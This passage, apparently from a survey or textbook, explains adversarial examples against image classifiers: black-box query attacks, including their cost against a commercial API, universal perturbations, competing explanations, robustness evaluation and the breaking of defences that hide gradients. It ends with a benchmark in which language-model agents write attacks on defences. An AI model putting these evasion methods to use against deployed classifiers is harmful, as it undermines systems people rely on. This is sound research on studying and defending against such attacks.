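The choice of substitute matters when the target is partly resistant to attack. Examples that Mądry and colleagues made on a standard network left their resistant CIFAR-10 network with 86.0 percent accuracy, barely below its 87.3 percent on unaltered images. Examples made on a second resistant network, trained separately in the same way, reduced it to 64.2 percent. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports more broadly that examples made on adversarially trained models lowered the accuracy of other models more than examples made on standard models did. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no consistent relation between a model's rank and how well its examples transferred.

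If a suitable public model already exists, a transfer attack requires no queries to the target before the attack itself. Otherwise, the attacker has to obtain thousands of labels and train a substitute model. Success is uncertain in either case, particularly when the attacker wants a specific wrong label.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can submit many images may not need a substitute model. The most direct method estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the output changes. However, a 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so testing each one slightly higher and slightly lower would take more than half a million queries per gradient.

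*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that changes all the image's values at once. The attack generates a random pattern u and queries the model twice, once with a little of u added to the image and once with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two probabilities for the target class measures how strongly that probability rises in the direction of u. Multiplying each pattern by its difference and averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attack uses in ordinary PGD steps.

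When a service reveals only the top label and its probability, the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually brings it closer to the original image while keeping the target label on top. If the service reveals no probabilities, the attack adds random noise to the current image many times and counts how often the target label stays on top. This count replaces the missing probability, but each count takes many queries.

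Ilyas and colleagues tested the three versions on an ImageNet classifier with a budget of 0.05 and randomly chosen target labels. They also note that Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its detectors at the time. The last column gives the cost of the median number of queries at that price.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
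|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

By comparison, *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that PGD with access to the weights succeeded on 99.9 percent of images with 20 queries each. That test used the same type of network and the same budget, but counted any wrong label as a success, which is an easier goal.

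Hiding the probabilities thus didn't prevent the 2018 attack, but it made the attack require over 200 times as many queries. Later methods need far fewer. The label-only attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses about 15 queries per image in its preparatory stage against standard models and about 25 against robust ones, and its success rate drops only when it is allowed fewer than 20 queries in total. A limit of a few thousand queries per customer could have stopped the 2018 label-only attack but may not stop its successors.

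### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change a network's label for most images. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a collection of photographs. For each photograph whose label the pattern does not yet change, it finds the smallest additional change that would take the photograph across a class boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and projects the result back into the budget. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the collection.

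The researchers computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. No pixel value changed by more than 10 of the 255 brightness levels. The fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changed, whether or not the original label was correct, ranged from 77.8 to 93.7 percent across six networks. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than the number of classes, changed the labels of more than 30 percent of the test images on one network.

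These patterns also fooled networks other than the one used to compute them, though less often, with fooling rates of 39.2 to 74.0 percent. The rates were highest between networks of similar design. The networks classified most of the altered images into a small number of classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images, so a shift in a fixed direction often ends in one of them. After one network was trained further on images with such patterns, a new pattern computed against it had a fooling rate of 76.2 percent, down from 93.7 percent before the training.

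Later work simplified the method and reduced the data it needs. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) computes a universal perturbation by running PGD on the average loss over many images, instead of the loss on one. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports patterns made without training images. Their average fooling rate was 69.24 percent on the networks used to compute them and 45.13 percent on others. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) found a single pattern that disrupted several large models for analysing tissue images, while random noise had a negligible effect.

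An attacker does almost all the work for a universal perturbation in advance. Once the attacker has the pattern, they only have to add it to each new image, without computing a gradient or querying the model.

### What a failed attack shows

When an attack succeeds, the altered image proves that the model errs within the budget. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed it. Attacks can therefore only set an upper limit on robust accuracy.

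Defensive distillation blocked some attacks without making networks much more robust. It trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first, and divides the scores by a constant such as 100 before the softmax, but only during training. The defence reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent in early tests. Carlini and Wagner found that it had made the scores roughly 80 times as large, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Attacks that relied on those probabilities then had no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the scores before the softmax, succeeded on every image, with perturbations only slightly larger than on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM kept failing even after a correction restored its gradients.

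In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded each step of PGD against three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing. One network had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule measured accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and three random starts.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack budget 0.1 | Attack budget 0.2 |
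|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose along similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 73 and 75 percent. Durgule compares the curves with the networks' accuracies at a budget of 0.2, which were 8 and 68 percent, and concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. Because this comparison uses two different budgets, it does not show that similar loss curves can accompany very different accuracies at the same budget.

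The conclusion is still correct in principle, because an average loss does not determine the number of errors. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on each of two images. Its average loss is 0.51, and both answers are right. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.38, the average loss is still 0.51, but the second answer is wrong.

The network trained with a budget of 0.1 correctly classifies 73 percent of images attacked at that budget, but only about one in twelve when the budget is doubled. Even the 73 percent is an upper limit, since more steps, more restarts or a different attack might find errors that these runs missed. Durgule recommends repeating the test with AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks.

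## Why small perturbations change the output

A successful attack shows that a harmful perturbation exists, but not why one lies so close to almost every image. Much of the research has focused on four explanations. Networks may respond too linearly to their inputs. A robust classifier may be impossible in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training data may contain patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse. The set of inputs that a network assigns to each class may be far too large. The explanation matters for defence because designers can change an architecture or a training set but not the geometry of the input space.

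### Linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an image can alter a network's output because of the network's linear behavior. If an attacker can change each of n pixel values by ε, and the weights of a linear classifier have an average size of m, the attacker can move the score by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the permitted change per pixel stays the same. Earlier researchers had attributed the errors to extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting, which would make a deep network's output so irregular that small pockets of error lie near every image.

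The argument also depends on deep networks being nearly linear, and designers have largely made them so. A common activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its graph is two straight pieces, which makes networks easier to train. Even with an S-shaped activation function, designers usually tune the network to stay on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

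Linear classifiers are vulnerable too, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed by attacking the classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Common remedies for overfitting, such as averaging several models, did not significantly reduce the vulnerability of deep networks. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, resisted attacks better, but such strongly nonlinear models are harder to train.

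The argument has a gap, because the effect grows with n only if the weights do not shrink as n increases. Suppose a classifier tells all-white images from all-black ones by averaging the pixel values and comparing the result with 0.5. Each weight is 1/n, so changing every pixel by ε moves the average by exactly ε. This classifier is linear but very robust, since an attacker has to change every pixel by 0.5 however many pixels the image has. A linear classifier is fragile only if the sum of the absolute values of its weights is large compared with the difference in score between the classes, and linearity does not explain why training would produce such weights.

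Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) further object, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, that linearity cannot easily explain why multi-step attacks work better than FGSM. Recomputing the gradient at each step does not help against a linear model, but it made attacks on Mądry and colleagues' resistant CIFAR-10 network clearly more successful. Linearity therefore explains the errors of undefended networks better than the remaining errors of resistant ones.

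### A theorem about untrained networks

Near-linearity has been proven for one kind of network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Each network has a single output, whose sign decides between two classes. Daniely and Mehalel prove that, for any given input with values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant L2 length flips the sign with probability at least 95 percent over the random choice of weights.

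A simplified version of the proof follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. It rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at the starting image is at most some constant a in size.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 along the whole path. Moving a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The third fact makes the network nearly linear around the image. Neither a nor C depends on the number of pixels, while the L2 length of a typical image grows with the square root of that number, so the change needed to flip the sign gets smaller relative to the image as the number of pixels grows.

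The theorem requires random, untrained weights, a number of layers that stays fixed as images grow, and layers that do not widen too much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for it.

The result shows that a network can be sensitive to small changes before it has learned anything from data, but not that this sensitivity persists after training. An untrained network's labels are also meaningless, so flipping one does not turn a correct answer into an error.

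### High-dimensional geometry

Some results require almost no assumptions about the classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the volume lies close to any set that contains half of it. In the cube of all images with values between 0 and 1, at most e^(−πε²) of the volume lies further than an L2 distance of ε from such a set. This bound is about 4 percent at a distance of 1, and less than one part in 13,000 at 1.74, the L2 distance produced by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. By comparison, two random points in the cube of CIFAR-10-sized images are typically about 22.6 apart.

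Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to "cat". The rest of the cube then contains more than half of the volume, so nearly every point in the "cat" region lies a short distance from a point with a different label. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used a similar argument for data on two concentric spheres. If a classifier is wrong on even a small fixed share of a sphere, most of the points it classifies correctly lie close to an error.

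*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to image classes in the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the bound as

P ≥ 1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

P is the probability that an image from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε. U is the maximum of the class's probability density, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1.74, P is above 99.999 percent for any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to the class.

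The argument depends on U not being too large. At ε = 1.74, the bound guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 150,000. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this premise by fitting a box around each class in three image collections and measuring its volume. They started with a few hundred or more images per class and added rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed copies to reach a total of at least 30,000.

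For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of e^(−0.80n), where n is the number of pixel values, 3,072. This is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube, so the density must reach at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷ somewhere. At this density, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for changes averaging about half the full brightness range. At 96 × 96 pixels, the classes were even more localised, with an exponent of 2.91 per pixel value instead of 0.80.

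Copies of a few hundred originals cannot represent a whole class, so the true volumes may be much larger. But for the theorem to apply at ε = 1.74, the exponent at 32 × 32 pixels would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.004. People's judgements also suggest that the theorem's premises do not hold for photographs. The theorem covers any division of the cube into classes, including the one people make, so if its premises held, nearly every photograph would have a nearby version that people label differently. Yet people with time to look still name images correctly after perturbations of this size.

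Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Localisation alone does not guarantee one, but the proof shows that it is sufficient if the classes are also far enough apart. Measuring this separation is generally intractable for real photographs, so the theory neither establishes nor rules out a robust classifier for them.

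Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of input dimension by resizing the same pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and training four architectures at each size, without a defence and with three different ones. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90 percent of attacks succeeded. For the most robust model at each size, this figure fell between the smallest and largest sizes by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures that the model had to match to their generators.

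These figures describe the change per value. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 image, so if the total L2 length of the change had stayed the same, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39. It fell by less, so the total length rose by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. Attacks on larger images are easier to hide because they spread the change over more pixels, even though the total change is larger. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the network architecture.

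### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then distinguish two properties:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means that it helps to predict the label.
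- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker changes each image within the budget to make y · f(x) as low as possible.

For example, if y · f(x) averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the feature still averages 0.3 and is robust. A feature that averages only 0.3 drops to −0.2 under the same attack, so it predicts the wrong class and is non-robust. Standard training doesn't penalize non-robust features, because the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the labels. A texture that people cannot see reduces the loss as much as an ear or a tail does if it predicts the class equally well.

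The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain features of this kind:

1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random (in which case it may occasionally be the right one) or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a "deer".
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier assign the target class to the image.
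4. Replace the image's label with the target class, so that a picture that looks like a cat now has the label "deer".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If the perturbations reflected only quirks of the first classifier, training on them should not help the second network classify ordinary images. The table shows the second network's accuracy on unaltered test images.

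| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed-rule target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is lower but more informative. In that training set, images that look like cats are labeled "deer", so a network that relied on visible shapes would classify the cats in the test set as deer and score close to zero. The actual score of 43.7 percent means that much of what the network learned came from the perturbations, and that the same patterns occur in ordinary photographs.

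This account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with one network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

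### Replies to the experiment

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the central result with their own code. The disagreement is therefore about what the result means.

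Robust features are one alternative explanation. A perturbation towards "deer" might slightly strengthen visible deer-like features, and with random labels no other visible pattern would predict the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With the random-label images, the classifier reached 23.5 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features explain part of that result. They do not explain the fixed-rule result, because the classifier trained on those images reached only 6.81 percent, which is below chance.

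*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1 percent test accuracy, then trained a new network only on the 18,768 training images that the first had misclassified, using the first network's wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7 percent on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04 percent of real MNIST digits. Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the first model, and that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a case of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

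In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that a form of distillation takes place, but argue that this supports their case, because the second network can only become accurate by imitation if the features it copies are useful for real images. They also suggest that Wallace's mislabelled images contain ordinary visual clues. For example, a half-trained network may call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and this association also helps to identify real frogs. Wallace's experiment thus shows that perturbations are not necessary for learning from wrong labels, but it does not show what a network learns when perturbations are the only helpful clue.

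*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most damaging reply to a broad reading of the paper. Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others still give the correct label. At each step, the attack adds the gradients of these ten networks to the gradient of the target. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with a budget of 8/255, giving each class the label of the next one. The last two columns show how often the new network gave ordinary test images their correct label and how often it gave them the label assigned by the rule.

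| Perturbation | Fools the target | Transfers to a new network | Correct label | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations are as effective against their target as ordinary ones, but they hardly transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. They exploit accidents of one network, or "bugs". The top row also qualifies the original finding, since the new network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it followed the hidden patterns more often, giving the correct label 33.2 percent of the time and the label under the rule 27.3 percent. The relative influence of hidden and visible patterns depends on the norm and the budget.

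Nakkiran also made a data set with no obvious non-robust features, much like the black and white images in the averaging example. Pixel values ran from about −1 for black to +1 for white, with noise of up to 0.1, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost all test images. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the cause in this case was overfitting to wrong labels.

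Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that removing bugs will not be enough to prevent adversarial examples while useful non-robust features remain in the data. Nakkiran's experiments do not contradict this narrower claim.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are. They built one set of images containing only the features a standard classifier uses (non-robust) and another containing only those an adversarially trained classifier uses (robust). They trained networks on each set using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that learn from unlabeled images, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then used a simple linear classifier on top of each network to measure what it had learned, as a share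 of what the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest share across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This conclusion is compatible with the fixed-rule experiment, which only requires the features to predict labels under supervised training, but it weakens the suggestion that non-robust features are as informative as the features people use.

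Li and colleagues also retested another result from the 2019 paper. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that standard training produced a fairly robust classifier when the training set kept only the features of an adversarially trained network, which suggested that changing the data might be enough to make a classifier robust. Under the stronger attacks of AutoAttack, however, a classifier trained on such a set was only 12.37 percent accurate at an L∞ budget of 4/255. There is therefore stronger evidence that the data contribute to the problem than that better data alone would solve it.

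### Oversized class regions

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network classifies as "cat" with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of "cat" exceeds 0.9.

They estimate the number of dimensions of the set with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

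(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares is 36/18 = 2. The ratio is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance. If all 3,072 directions have the same variance, the ratio is 3,072.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same classes. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. In a test of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the regions for real descriptions. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

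They propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. To make the idea precise, they model the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of images with D values. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by 1/6 per coordinate in mean squared terms, and in the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this difference. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance. With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the first term is about 510. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for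 one with all 3,072.

The formula also shows that high dimension alone does not bring a region close to an image. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but an R of 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, almost as much as one with 10 dimensions. The large fall in the simulations depends on large radii, which the researchers chose to match the estimated volume of the network's region. The participation ratio does not reflect this difference in size, because shrinking a set evenly in all directions leaves the ratio unchanged. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the L2 length of a full 8/255 perturbation. The model makes it plausible that the regions are relatively close to any image, but it does not predict errors within the usual perturbation budget.

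The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have regions with fewer dimensions, and that these regions lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70 percent. As robustness increased, the average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs also rose. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable animals. In one network with 71.07 percent robust accuracy, the recognisable animals came from the classes with the fewest dimensions, which were deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140).

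This correlation does not establish a cause, because none of the experiments changed the dimension while holding everything else fixed. Adversarial training, the main source of robustness in such networks, could reduce the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. The distance result also nearly follows from the definition of robustness, since a network whose output changes slowly will normally need a larger input change before it assigns high confidence to a new class.

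The sampling method may also have produced part of the pattern. Every search starts from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions and stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network this happens after a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure noise and keep its high dimension. The published variances fit this explanation, since they peak near 0.1 for standard networks, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction. The dimension may therefore partly measure how far each search had to move from its starting noise. Even so, standard networks do confidently assign noise to ordinary classes, as Nguyen and colleagues had already found with evolved images.

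Robustness does not always require a region with few dimensions. The averaging classifier for black and white images labels an image "white" if its average brightness is high enough. The region of such images has as many dimensions as the space of all images, yet changing each pixel by less than 0.5 cannot make the classifier label a black image "white". Photographs of cats and dogs are much harder to separate, so robust classification of them may still require a region with few dimensions.

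### Compatible explanations and rival predictions

Most of these explanations can be true together. Non-robust features help explain which directions a trained network responds to, and near-linearity explains why many tiny changes along such a direction add up. Together, they could produce regions of confident output that extend close to every image. Overfitting can make a network vulnerable along further directions specific to that network, as in Nakkiran's experiments. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, may also contribute. The claim that geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable fits the evidence less well, because natural image classes are far too localised for the theorems behind it to apply.

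Higher resolution makes attacks less visible under almost any of these explanations, so that trend does not help to choose between them. Whether a perturbation transfers to other networks is more informative. If it exploits a feature of the data, it should transfer, and another network should be able to learn from it. Neither should happen if it exploits an accident of a single network. Ordinary PGD perturbations meet both conditions and Nakkiran's meet neither, so networks trained on CIFAR-10 have both kinds of weakness. More data or less overfitting might remove the accidents, but would leave any non-robust feature that really predicts the label.

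The linearity and non-robust features explanations imply different roles for training. If the near-linear structure of networks were the only cause, the choice of training data would matter little. The theorem on random networks shows that networks can be sensitive to small perturbations before training, but in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, the same architecture became robust or fragile depending on how long it was trained.

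Testing the hypothesis of Salvatore and colleagues would require a training method that reduces the dimension of a network's class regions without using adversarial examples, an experiment they did not run. If high dimension is a cause of vulnerability, accuracy under strong attacks should rise. If accuracy stays near zero, the low dimension of robust networks is a side effect of how they were trained.

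## Robustness: how it is measured, trained for and proved

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. It is much harder to measure than clean accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, point out that computing it exactly under a norm budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network.

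Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy by finding an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. An attack then finds adversarial examples for 300 of the 900, so robust accuracy is at most 60 percent. A separate method proves that no permitted change would make the network misclassify 450 of the others, so robust accuracy is at least 45 percent. Whether the network is robust on the remaining 150 images is unknown. Better attacks can lower the upper limit, and better proofs can raise the lower one. Croce and colleagues publish only upper limits, because proofs often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks that were not trained to make such proofs easier.

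A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. If a second attack also fools 300 of the 900 images, including 100 that the first attack fooled, the two together fool 500. That leaves 400 of the 1,000 test images, so the upper limit on robust accuracy falls from 60 to 40 percent. Averaging the two results would wrongly leave it at 60.

### Defences that hid the gradient

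Weak attacks have repeatedly made ineffective defences look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they denied the attacker a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the threat models in the defences' own papers.

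The defences hid their gradients in three ways, and each called for a different attack:

- **Shattered gradients.** A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a value from 0.42 to 0.43 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the image through the rounding step as usual but leaves that step out when computing the gradient. The result is accurate enough because the rounded image is close to the original.
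- **Random gradients.** If a defence alters each image at random, the gradient from a single run can mislead. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** A defence that processes the image in a long loop behaves like an extremely deep network, whose gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so avoids computing a gradient through it.

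These attacks reduced the accuracy of the six broken defences to between 0 and 9 percent. These figures are for the defences alone, though some of the original papers combined them with adversarial training. The seventh defence kept 55 percent accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and the stronger one kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

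Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. One is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails, even though it can replace the picture altogether. Others are that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or that one large step works better than many small ones.

Testing improved after this. Almost no defence papers in 2017 reported an adaptive attack, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Many of those evaluations had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one.

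One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at one point does not predict the loss a short distance away. The defence's paper reported 50.0 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. Adversarial training alone does far better than that, so the added defence had made the network weaker.

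Another of the thirteen defenses tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each input and rejecting it if the class scores shifted more than usual. Its paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4 percent. Standard attacks are easy to detect this way because they produce images either very close to a class boundary or classified with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and perturbed the input until its scores matched that image's. The detection rate fell to 17 percent, and then to zero once the attack also took the noise into account.

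No single method would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test can catch many weak defences with little effort. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness results to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. A third attack searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth uses only the model's scores, so hiding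 the gradient does not stop it.

One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 7 and 4, and the correct class has the 10. The new loss is the negative of the correct class's lead divided by the gap between the first and third scores, which is here −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the scores by 100, this value stays the same, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

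Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percent. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, so it can be used alongside the specialised attacks that Tramèr and colleagues call for.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models at fixed budgets. It excludes models with zero gradients, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because a standard attack cannot test them reliably. It also flags doubtful results for admitted models and publishes any lower figures that outside researchers obtain with their own attacks. In the 2021 ranking, the leading CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.58 percent under AutoAttack and 66.56 percent under the strongest attack reported. AutoAttack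 therefore seems nearly as effective as more specialised attacks on models of this kind. However, the rules also exclude sound defences that use random components.

### Language models as attackers

It now seems that some adaptive attacks can be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, language models that can write and run programs. Each agent received a defence's description and code, and had to produce images that fooled it. The strongest combination of agents broke 37 percent of the defences taken from real research code and 87 percent of those rewritten as teaching exercises.

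Results on the exercises were a poor guide to results on real code. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 percent of the exercises and the newer Opus 4 broke 79 percent, but on real defences Sonnet 3.5 succeeded 13 percent of the time and Opus 4 30 percent.

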